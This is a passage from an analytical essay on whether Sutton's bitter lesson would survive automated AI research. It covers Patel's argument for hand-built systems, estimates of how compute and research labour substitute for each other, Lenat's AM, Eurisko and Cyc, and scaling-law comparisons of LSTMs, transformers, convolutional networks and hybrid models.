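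But apart from "other", the eleven families that Wen and colleagues listed, such as distillation and data filtering, are all ways of training or using a neural network. Even with a perfect score for variety, the agents would still have been working within search and learning. That is reasonable for a problem about training models, but the fix doesn't address the deeper form of lock-in. None of these experiments tested whether automated researchers would notice a promising method that involved neither search nor learning.

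### How a system was found and how it works

Even complete success for automated research would leave open what kind of AI systems it produces. Search and learning can dominate the process of discovering a system and still lead to a product that works through a lot of specific structure.

Clune uses evolution as an example, though for a different purpose. Evolution is a very general process that varies organisms and keeps those that reproduce. Yet it produced the animal brain, which he describes as many different modules "wired together in a particular way". Someone who knew only the process would probably have expected something much more uniform.

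Some of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found have the same character. One scores each training example on four signals, including how well its label matches those of similar examples and whether the weak model was moderately unsure about it. It then trains on the half of the examples with the highest weighted totals. You might take it for a human engineer's work. Wen and colleagues say that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with. One idea that worked on conversations carried over to mathematics but failed on computer code. The agents' methods grew more complicated early on, but then stayed about as complicated while the scores continued to rise.

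Whether such a product counts against the bitter lesson depends on why built-in structure is supposed to be bad. If it is bad because people put it there, then structure that a machine discovers is harmless. Sutton's advice to build in only the methods of discovery fits this reading. But his argument about the long run also depends on the claim that specific structure makes a system worse at using more compute. A corner bonus would slow an Othello program's improvement just as much whether a person or an automated researcher added it.

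An automated researcher might well add handcrafted knowledge. Of the two hypothetical Othello programs from the start, the handcrafted one begins stronger, and the self-taught one catches up after ten doublings of compute. If the researcher's reward is playing strength on today's hardware, it should choose the handcrafted program, and searching harder won't change that. If its reward is strength after 15 doublings, it should choose the self-taught program, which would then be 200 points ahead. The same research process leads to different programs because someone chose a different test.

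Supporters can fairly reply that human research was also a long search judged by the benchmarks of its time, and it still arrived at more general systems. But people had to keep their designs for years because redesigning them took so much skilled work. An automated laboratory that could easily redesign its systems for every new chip would have less need for lasting designs.

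## The case that abundant research labour would overturn it

Letting AI systems do the research could lead to frequent redesign. In his 2025 interview with Sutton, Patel suggested a more radical possibility, that developers might return to hand-crafted systems.

Patel took the bitter lesson to mean that human tinkering does improve AI systems but scales much worse than compute, so methods that use compute win. Sutton agreed. Patel then asked about a time after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. A company could then run millions of AI researchers, and "their stock will be growing as fast as compute". He suggested that this would remove the reason for avoiding hand-crafted solutions, and that it might make sense to have those researchers build "good old-fashioned AI", the rule-based kind that general methods displaced.

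Sutton resisted the premise, saying that anyone who has AGI is already done. When Patel answered that people would still want superhuman skill at particular tasks, Sutton replied that AGIs that weren't already superhuman would have no superhuman knowledge to pass on. He asked why anyone would bring in another agent's expertise when AlphaZero had done so well by learning from experience alone.

His point about superhuman knowledge is weaker than it sounds. Nobody on the Deep Blue team could have beaten Kasparov in a match, yet the features they wrote by hand helped a machine do it. Programmers can combine and test far more knowledge than any of them could use in a game. The AlphaZero example is better, but DeepMind replaced human experts' knowledge with experience from a perfect simulator, so the example doesn't show what to do when expertise is as easy to get as experience.

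Patel tried once more, asking whether progress beyond AGI would come from making methods simpler still, or whether billions of AI researchers could "add complexity as needed". This time Sutton didn't defend the lesson. He said "Who cares about that?" and called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history". He seems to have meant that more interesting questions would arise by then, but he didn't rebut Patel's argument.

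### What an hour of research costs

Suppose an hour of a researcher's time costs $100 and a unit of compute costs $1. The wage stays fixed while the price of compute halves every two years. After *t* years, an hour of human research costs as much as

100 × 2^(t/2) units of compute.

That is 100 units today and 3,200 after ten years, a 32-fold increase. The price assumption is crude, but its direction is right. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that no standard price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper rapidly and wages don't.

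Suppose a company can solve a problem in two ways. A hand-built program takes 1,000 hours of research, and a general method takes 500,000 units of compute and hardly any research. Suppose also that AI systems can do the research, and that each hour of it takes 100 units of compute.

| Solution | Cost today | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| General method | $500,000 | $15,625 |
| Hand-built by people | $100,000 | $100,000 |
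| Hand-built by AI systems | $100,000 | $3,125 |

With human researchers, the hand-built program costs less for about four and a half years, until compute is five times cheaper. After that, the general method is cheaper by a growing margin, as Sutton's history would suggest. With AI researchers, the hand-built program costs a fifth as much as the general method. Cheaper compute lowers both costs by the same proportion, so that ratio stays constant and waiting no longer favours the general method.

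The compute needed for an hour of research might not stay fixed, though. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of AI researchers a company can run as

A × K / c,

where K is the compute available for running them, c is the compute one of them needs at the start, and A measures how much more efficient the algorithms have since become. If A doubles, the same computers run twice as many researchers, and an hour of research costs half as much compute. The relative price would then move in the opposite direction from the one it took during Sutton's seventy years. But better algorithms usually make the general method cheaper too, so hand-building gains an extra advantage only if it becomes cheaper to run AI researchers faster than it becomes cheaper to train everything else.

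### What would survive of the lesson

The price of researchers relative to compute is only one of the four explanations for the bitter lesson. If abundant research labour removes that explanation, it may also remove a second, researchers' attachment to their own approach. But built-in knowledge could still slow a system's later improvement, and the world could be too complex to write down.

Once research hours and computer time both come out of the same compute budget, developers can compare how much each method gains when that budget doubles. The handcrafted Othello program had a lead of 400 points but gained only 20 per doubling, against 60 for its self-taught rival. Those 20 points came from faster hardware alone, because the number of programmers stayed the same. If AI systems write the program, doubling the budget also doubles the hours they spend on new rules. If those extra hours add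 another 50 points per doubling, the handcrafted program gains 70 and the rival never catches up. If they add only 30, the handcrafted program gains 50 and the rival still catches up, but after 40 doublings instead of ten.

Patel's argument requires both cheap labour and hand-built knowledge that keeps improving programs as the labour grows. The knowledge may not do so, because rules interact. A bonus for corners changes how the program should value the squares beside them, so each new rule may need checking against the old ones. A program with *n* rules has about n²/2 pairs to check. If checking takes most of the work, doubling the labour allows only about 41% more rules. Good design can reduce the number of pairs that matter, but the problem is familiar to people who maintain large software.

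Sutton's big world hypothesis creates a different difficulty. A million AI researchers in a data centre, however cheap, couldn't write down in advance what a particular company's clients want, because they haven't observed those clients. A system has to observe them, and it may as well learn from what it observes, without a researcher turning the observations into rules.

Patel's argument is therefore much stronger for chess engines, compilers or chemistry software, where the relevant facts are fixed and a researcher can look them up or work them out. Even in these cases, an automated laboratory that writes thousands of rules and keeps the ones that test well is still using search, although the resulting program would look hand-built.

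### Ideas need experiments

The price comparison is based on the assumption that an hour of research produces results by itself. This is nearly true for an Othello rule, because a computer can quickly test the rule over thousands of games. It is less true for a new way of training a large language model, because the only convincing test may be an expensive training run.

How useful abundant research labour would be depends on what else the research needs. Suppose each useful result takes 1 unit of compute for an AI researcher's thinking and 9 units for experiments. Then 1,000 units produce 100 results. If the thinking took no compute, they would produce 111. With the proportions reversed, eliminating the compute for thinking would raise the number from 100 to 1,000.

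Economists describe this by asking whether two inputs are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. AI researchers might, for example, design experiments so carefully that they need far fewer of them. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as bicycle frames are without wheels. The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts a number on this. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. A standard formula for the amount of research that comes from compute K and labour L, with equal weight on each, is

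F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table works out what happens when labour grows 900-fold and compute for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Relation between compute and labour | Research compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | No increase |
| 0.5 | Complements | 2 times |
| 1 | Borderline | 30 times |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | About 300 times |

When σ is 0.5, even infinite labour would only double the research. When σ is 2.58, there is no ceiling.

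### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. Suppose a company wants a given amount of research for the lowest cost. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, the company will buy σ% more compute per employee. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations.

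Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies' compute per employee rose even faster than its relative price fell. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because researchers at these companies often need to test ideas on models almost as large as the company's best one, and those models have grown enormously. Each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, but the companies hadn't used staff in place of experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments would be perfect complements.

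In the table, those two estimates are the difference between 300 times as much research and no increase at all. The data can't settle which is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, at every company and in every year, on the strength of one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute and experiments took 90%. (The two sources may not draw the line between research and training in the same place.)

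The first estimate isn't secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies complements, and 0.89 is close enough to 1 that the true value could be on either side. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

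The contrast between the two versions still helps distinguish two kinds of research. In one, small experiments are enough to judge an idea, so cheaper compute allows more of them and clever design can make each more informative. In the other, an idea's benefit appears only at scale, so every candidate needs a large run and adding researchers lengthens the queue.

### Nine hundred times the labour

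The figure of 900 comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. The interviewers also asked them to assume that there was enough compute to run the copies and that compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate.

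The researchers estimated that AI progress might go 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed that they were very unsure. Even a 20-fold change, though enormous by ordinary standards, is small compared with 900. On the equal-weights formula, the range corresponds to values of σ between about 0.5 and 0.93, so their guesses imply that labour and compute are complements. The match is loose, because the pace of progress isn't the same as the amount of research.

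Most of them named the time and compute for experiments as the main constraint. One said that their company already had a backlog of experiments, so more people to think of new ones wouldn't help enormously. But they disagreed about how much more researchers could learn from each experiment. One thought that many people had already mastered choosing experiments well, and that noise in the results limited how much better anyone could get. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and that AI researchers would pick more of those. Avoiding subtle mistakes, such as carefully running an experiment that turns out to answer the wrong question, might also save a lot of time and compute.

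The sample was very small, five people from the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought says they probably represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. All were guessing about a situation nobody had seen. Their account of where the constraints lie is more useful than their numbers, because they had run such experiments themselves.

Some of the interview answers support Patel's idea. One researcher said that fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a narrower purpose, uses little compute and is limited more by a shortage of talent. With abundant labour, a company might produce many more specialised models. The same researcher expected AI researchers to find much better prompts and supporting software. For small experiments, programming time also tends to cost more than compute, so abundant labour could let a company run many more of them.

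Reasoning from first principles, Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in redesigning the architecture. They also explain why such a burst of progress might stop. If a piece of low-level code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double its speed. And if training needs two processes whose costs add up, and AI researchers can improve only one of them, making that one practically free still leaves the full cost of the other.

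If research labour were abundant, hand-crafting would flourish in the software around large models and in narrow versions of them. The expensive general method underlying those models would change slowly, because changing it requires experiments that labour can't replace. Abundant labour might even entrench the transformer for a time.

### Can better algorithms provide the experiments?

Better algorithms might loosen the constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a world in which AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. They accept that fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, but think workarounds are plausible. Past improvements in algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, and the AI systems could find more such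 improvements. They cite an OpenAI finding that the best image recognition programs of 2017 could match the results of the best from 2012 with an eighteenth of the computing power to run.

This seems to contradict an assumption Whitfill and Wu make in their version with frontier experiments, that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments. A company that trains models twice as efficiently will build a better model with the same computers, and a test at that new frontier will take the same share of its compute as before.

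Both can be right, because they are describing different goals. For a fixed target, such as recognising images as well as the best program of 2012, each gain in efficiency allows more experiments. A company that always wants to beat its latest model keeps raising its target and uses the gains to reach it. Hand-crafted solutions would mostly serve fixed targets, so this supports Patel's argument for particular tasks but gives it little support at the frontier.

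AI companies can also buy more compute. One of Forethought's interviewees expected them to fund this by putting some of their automated workers on profitable tasks. That would relieve the bottleneck by adding computation, which Sutton's essay credits for much of the field's past progress.

### How many researchers, and how good

Patel's millions of AI researchers also have to be good enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to economic models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

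He instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and people do the rest. Even if the compute for running AI researchers were unlimited, total research couldn't exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − s))

times what the human staff could do alone. Here *s* measures how easily one task can make up for another, and he sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times. If it can do 90%, the ceiling is about 370 times. The last few tasks that need people matter a great deal, and research labour becomes abundant only when AI can do almost everything.

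Raising the ceiling isn't enough either, because the same computers must also run more and more AI work, which requires better efficiency. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress accelerated without any new compute or people in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them, and published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. That rate would also determine whether an hour of automated research comes to take less compute, so the price illustration is uncertain too. His model deliberately leaves out the compute that experiments need. The 49% therefore covers only how AI thinking might speed up further thinking, and the need for experiments could still slow progress.

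Cunningham and colleagues read present conditions more sceptically. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests, and follow one round of improvement. If better algorithms make training 10% more efficient, the next model scores about 0.6 points higher. They roughly estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each point makes AI research 9% more productive, so research productivity rises by 5% or 6%. Historically, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, so this yields another 5% or 6% in efficiency. Each round is therefore smaller than the one before, and the effect fades. For it to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

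They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and think the 9% has been rising. They also cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They have no figure for the starting share, which may have been tiny, but the growth shows that AI labour is beginning to use computers that would otherwise run experiments.

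Sutton raised a similar choice with Patel. An AI that gets more computing power could use it to make itself more capable, or to create a copy that studies something else and reports back. He didn't know which would be better, and he worried that absorbing what the copy had learned could corrupt the original. A laboratory of a million AI researchers would face a milder version of that risk when it decided which of their findings to build into the next system.

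Patel's argument requires only AI systems that can replace human researchers using a steady amount of compute. This is a much weaker requirement than the self-sustaining acceleration that these economists study, although a company that met it would still have to pay for its experiments.

### AM, Eurisko and Cyc

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM, which explored mathematics, combined automated discovery with hand-built knowledge. It started with elementary ideas about sets and worked its way to numbers and primes. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributes its power to a large body of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some of these hand-written rules guided AM towards fruitful topics, experiments and definitions, and others helped it judge whether what it found was useful or interesting.

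AM eventually stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown put this down to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Rules that worked for sets were less helpful once the program reached numbers. The obvious remedy was to have the program discover heuristics too, and Lenat built Eurisko to do this. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* reports that the program also extended the approach to several other kinds of task.

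Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design spaceship fleets and send them into battle. According to the journalist George Johnson, it easily won a tournament in 1981 and became the top-ranked player in the United States. It had designed its fleet on principles it discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor". Lenat told Johnson that he had never played the game by hand. As Patel's argument would predict, this is a small example of abundant machine labour finding specific, unobvious rules for a narrow problem where each test is an easily run simulated battle.

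Lenat's approach didn't generalise. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Lenat changed direction and in 1984 started Cyc, a project in which people wrote down everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic, so that later programs would have enough to reason and learn with. He worked on it until his death in 2023. Cyc had some specialised uses but never became the general reasoner he had hoped for, and language models learned much of the same knowledge from text.

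Cyc is an obvious candidate for Patel's argument, because it needed so much labour. Lenat and Feigenbaum had spoken of perhaps a few million facts. If writing and checking one fact takes ten minutes, five million take over 800,000 hours, or about 400 people working full time for a year. A thousand AI systems working around the clock at a human pace would need five weeks. If a shortage of labour held Cyc back, that obstacle is nearly gone. But more labour would have produced a larger Cyc with the same weaknesses if the trouble was that everyday knowledge is full of exceptions and that the facts interact. Cyc's history can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has ever had that much labour available.

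An AI system able to write a new Cyc would already contain the knowledge it was writing down, so the written version would add none. Sutton's question about bringing in another agent's expertise is hardest to answer here. The written version could still be useful, because a short program is faster and cheaper to run than a large network, and an engineer can inspect it. Stockfish's developers keep their specialised search for its speed, although Stockfish's network learned much of its chess from a more general program. If abundant research labour brings hand-built systems back, they are likely to be copies of what a general method has already learned, made to be cheaper to run and easier to check.

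## Whether architectural change is only normal science

On the Kuhnian reading of the bitter lesson, new architectures are normal science. It is hard to judge by inspection whether a change is routine, but researchers can measure how it affects performance at different compute budgets. A change that saves the same share of compute at every budget looks like ordinary improvement, but one that raises the scaling exponent is harder to call routine because it changes how much the whole field can expect to gain from larger computers.

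### Constant factors and exponents

Suppose error falls as C^(−0.05) under an old design and as C^(−0.06) under a new one, where C is compute, and the two have the same error at one unit. To match the new design running on C units, the old one needs C^(0.06/0.05) = C^1.2 units, which is C^0.2 times as much, and this factor grows with C. The table compares this with a trick that makes the old design four times as efficient without changing its exponent.

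| Compute used by the improved version | Old design needs, to match the fourfold trick | Old design needs, to match the higher exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4 times as much | the same |
| 1,000 units | 4 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 1 million units | 4 times as much | 16 times as much |
| 1 billion units | 4 times as much | 63 times as much |

A researcher who ran the test at 1,000 units would think the two improvements were equally good. If the price of compute halves every 18 months, a company without the fourfold improvement can catch up by waiting three years, but no fixed wait makes up for a lower exponent.

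The better design can even look worse at first. If its error is 10% higher at one unit, it catches up only when C^0.01 reaches 1.1, at about 14,000 units. Every smaller experiment would favour the old design.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, which has to hold whatever the model will use later. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier token.

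In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they did worse on later tokens, as you would expect if their memory was what limited them. Changing a transformer's shape had far less effect. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold changed its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only a few percent. Choosing a transformer's shape therefore looked routine, but replacing the LSTM did not. However, the paper's comparison was between LSTMs and transformers of the same size, and the question here is about compute.

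Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made the comparison by compute. They trained networks with roughly 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same text, tuned each kind separately and kept the best results for each budget. Since nobody can predict text perfectly, they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss L and fitted

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α).

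The last column follows from their exponents.

| Design | Scaling exponent α | Extra compute that halves the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Transformer with 2017-style parts | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gap. This widening gap is the best evidence against treating all architectural change as normal science.

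The evidence also comes from tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues took their measurements at around 10^16 to 10^17 operations, then extended their curves about 100,000 times beyond the data, to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers makes training 352 times more efficient. Counting every innovation they considered, they estimate that training became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. These results are very sensitive to the curves' exponents. Narrowing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter lowers the total to 485, and widening it by a quarter raises the total to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured loss at 10^16 operations.

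They also admit that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But their results may also understate the gap, because their passages were only 128 tokens long and the LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues trained fell behind on later tokens.

An exponent also depends on the data and the details of training. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on progressively simpler text, sampled from smaller and smaller language models, and the exponent shifted steadily. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports the same set of scaling laws across several architectures and datasets, with exponents that depend on the details of training. Exponents from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Kaplan and colleagues,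 for example, found about 0.050 for transformers, but they didn't subtract a floor. The exponents 0.067 and 0.093 can be compared because both come from the same text and the same procedure.

Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture changes the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite several that found almost the same exponent for different architectures, and one on speech that found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. The claim that the transformer raised the exponent is plausible but, with so few comparisons, far from settled.

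### Refining the transformer

Engineers have revised most parts of the transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues restored the old versions of four parts: the non-linear step, the way the network rescales its internal values, the way it marks the order of tokens, and the schedule for shrinking the training steps. Multiplying the savings measured for each part predicted a combined saving of a factor of 3.55. The actual combined saving was only 1.33 (or 2.7 if you compare individual training runs instead of fitted curves). They compare the old parts to a Model T engine, which may perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes.

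These revisions barely changed the exponent, as the table above shows. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the weights, also had little effect on it, although the newer rule saved a factor of 1.67. Years of published improvements added up to a small constant factor, which is about as clear evidence of normal science as a scaling experiment could give.

Training data has improved more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newer designs reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and the newer text reduced it by a factor of 12. The designs run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, both transformers, so the factor of 3.7 measures refinement after the big change,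 the move to transformers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data and a handful of scale-dependent changes may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

Patel and Han warn against reading the 3.7 as the full value of the work on models. They think the work mattered mainly because it made huge training runs possible. As networks grow, the corrections computed during training can explode or vanish, and chips run out of memory. A fix for these problems may save nothing in a small run that would have worked without it. So their experiment could miss a contribution that is routine but essential.

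Bolder changes to the transformer have often worked poorly. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models with ten main architectures, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and fitted a slope for how fast each architecture improved with compute. The plain transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, although it wasn't the best at every size. Designs close to it did nearly as well, including one with an extra gating step that reached 0.49. A design built on lightweight convolutions reached only 0.32, and the Performer, which approximates attention with less compute, reached 0.25. Going from the second-largest model to the largest cut the loss by about 3% for the Performer and about 8% for the plain transformer.

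One variant, the Evolved Transformer, came out of an automated search. It had slightly lower loss than the plain Transformer at the smallest size and higher loss at the largest, where it also used more compute. Researchers who had tested only small models would have picked the wrong architecture for large ones.

These slopes aren't comparable with the exponents for LSTMs and modern transformers, because Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps instead of finding the best run for each budget. They also think they scaled the largest model of one kind badly. Still, their results count against the idea that architectures are interchangeable. They advise caution about using a drastic change to attention in an expensive run, and suggest that this risk explains why the largest language models stay close to the plain design. Engineers thus keep to routine changes because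 architecture matters a great deal here.

### Convolution and attention in vision

Architectures look most interchangeable in computer vision. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, reports that the model matched the performance of ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, with two to four times less compute. Hybrids of the two did slightly better than the Vision Transformer at small compute budgets, but the advantage disappeared in larger models. Many researchers concluded that attention scales better than convolution.

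Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that most such comparisons used old convolutional networks and gave them less compute. They took a purely convolutional design from 2021 and trained it on about four billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core hours on Google's AI chips. After further training on ImageNet, it labelled 90.4% of images correctly. By their estimates, Vision Transformers had reached 90.2% with 120,000 core hours, 90.3% with 130,000 and 90.45% with 280,000.

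They say their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion with a different convolutional design, which matched or outperformed transformers of similar size. This is the best case available for regarding architectural change as normal science, because convolutional networks and transformers process images very differently yet perform about equally well for the same compute.

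The result is some evidence against Sutton's claim that built-in structure slows later improvement, because the assumptions built into convolution apparently didn't slow it. But Smith and colleagues optimised their network for one type of chip and compared it with other teams' published scores, which came from models trained on slightly different images. Scores around 90% also leave little room for differences to show.

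### Benefits that appear only at scale

Some scale-dependent changes don't involve a new architecture, such as a change in how developers divide a fixed compute budget between a larger network and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that for ten times the compute, the network should grow about 5.4 times and the text about 1.9 times. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model that demonstrated it.

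Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the choice of recipe made little difference within the range where the earlier team had worked, but that the corrected recipe saved a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget and saves more at larger ones. A better way to divide a budget is ordinary work that no one would call a scientific revolution, yet its benefit grows with compute. Measurements of scaling therefore can't identify revolutions by themselves.

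They attribute 88% of their estimated efficiency gain since 2012 to two changes, the transformer and the new recipe. The percentage is calculated using logarithms because gains multiply. They conclude that progress is less smooth than the usual trend lines suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This closely resembles Kuhn's account of science, but their history contains only one change of architecture, so it gives little idea of how rare such changes are.

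A smooth trend can also be an illusion. In the worked example, suppose a company adopts the new design at 1,000 units of compute and then does nothing except buy more computers. By the time it reaches a million units, its advantage over the old design has quadrupled. Gundlach and colleagues give a real example. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary ones at any budget. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year if you compare successive models with LSTMs as budgets grow, but it doesn't rise at all if you compare them with ordinary transformers.

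This makes important designs hard to find, because a group with small computers can't see an advantage that only appears in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute would hold back the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the pattern could support an argument for or against runaway progress through software alone, depending on the other assumptions. The immediate danger for automated research is that a laboratory that screens thousands of ideas in small runs will keep the tricks that give fourfold gains but may discard a design as important as the transformer.

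### Why both sides claim the transformer

Defenders of the bitter lesson like the transformer because it assumes less than the networks it replaced. An LSTM is built to read text in order. Convolution assumes that nearby pixels are related. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives the QR code as a counterexample, since knowing one square helps little in predicting its neighbours. Attention lets the network learn from the data which parts of the input to connect.

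Critics reply that people designed attention and then had to add back some of the structure it lacked. A transformer's attention can't use word order on its own, so designers attach a code for each token's position. A better code alone improved training efficiency by 44% in tests by Gundlach and colleagues.

The transformer also suits graphics chips, which are good at doing many calculations at once. In training, it can process all the tokens in a passage simultaneously, while an LSTM can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499. The measured factors of 7.9 and 29 are based on operations rather than time, so they don't include the speed-up from working in parallel.

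Sutton's lesson leaves room for human inventors, since he wants people to invent methods that scale. The further claim that such inventions are routine is harder to defend. By 2023, according to the fitted curves, a design by a handful of people achieved what would otherwise have taken hundreds of times as much compute. The same design saved less than tenfold in the smallest experiments, and the saving grew because other people built enormous computers. It makes little sense to split the credit between the design and the compute when each multiplies the value of the other.

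### State-space models and hybrids

To give each token direct access to earlier ones, a transformer with full attention compares about five billion pairs of tokens in a passage of 100,000. State-space models, such as Mamba, return to a fixed-size memory like an LSTM's, but update it by a rule simple enough that chips can process a whole passage in parallel during training. Some developers now build hybrids, in which most layers use this kind of memory and a few keep attention. One large hybrid is Nvidia's Nemotron-H, released in 2025.

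A model with a fixed memory may do worse on tokens far into a passage, as Kaplan and colleagues observed in LSTMs, so keeping a few attention layers is a sensible precaution. Hybrids are attractive mainly because they need less memory and run faster on long texts. That could matter a great deal to a company that serves millions of users, but it reduces the cost of running a model, which an exponent for training doesn't measure.

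If hybrids match the transformer's loss and are merely more efficient to run, they are normal science even if they replace it everywhere. They would be a stronger counterexample if their loss fell faster with training compute. Testing this requires training both designs at many compute budgets and tuning them with equal care. One large hybrid that performs well wouldn't be enough evidence because, as the Performer showed, a more efficient form of attention may fall further behind as models grow.

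### What a Kuhnian would add

A scaling curve needs a fixed measure of success, such as the loss on a particular body of text. Kuhn's revolutions change what counts as success, so a curve can miss the change that interested him. The comparison of LSTMs with transformers, for instance, rests on the assumption that predicting the next token is the right test. Much of the change after 2017 was that researchers went from building a separate system for each task, such as translation or programming, to treating next-token prediction as preparation for nearly all of them.

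A Kuhnian can find more evidence in the history of computer vision. While transformers were replacing convolutional networks, researchers also changed how they judged networks. They had mostly trained each one from scratch on a specific dataset such as ImageNet, then began comparing networks pretrained on huge collections from the web. Smith and colleagues found "surprisingly little evidence" for the common belief that transformers scaled better. If convolutional networks were as good, scaling curves can't explain why the field left them. One practical reason is that transformers let engineers use similar components for images and text. A Kuhnian would also ask which network students learned to build first and which papers researchers tried to imitate.

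The transformer didn't come out of the kind of crisis that Kuhn described, though. The LSTM's trouble with long passages was familiar and gave nobody a reason to stop training networks on data. Defenders of search and learning can fairly say that their framework survived the change easily. But it would have survived almost any change of architecture, so its survival doesn't show that this one was routine. The measured exponents suggest that it wasn't, if they hold up in larger models.

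## Whether a successor to large language models would still be search and learning

Replacing the transformer would leave most of a language model's training in place, because the new network would still start by predicting text that people wrote. Several researchers want to replace text prediction too, and some of them call the result a new paradigm. Whether they are right depends on whether their systems would still search and learn.

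### Sutton's case against language models

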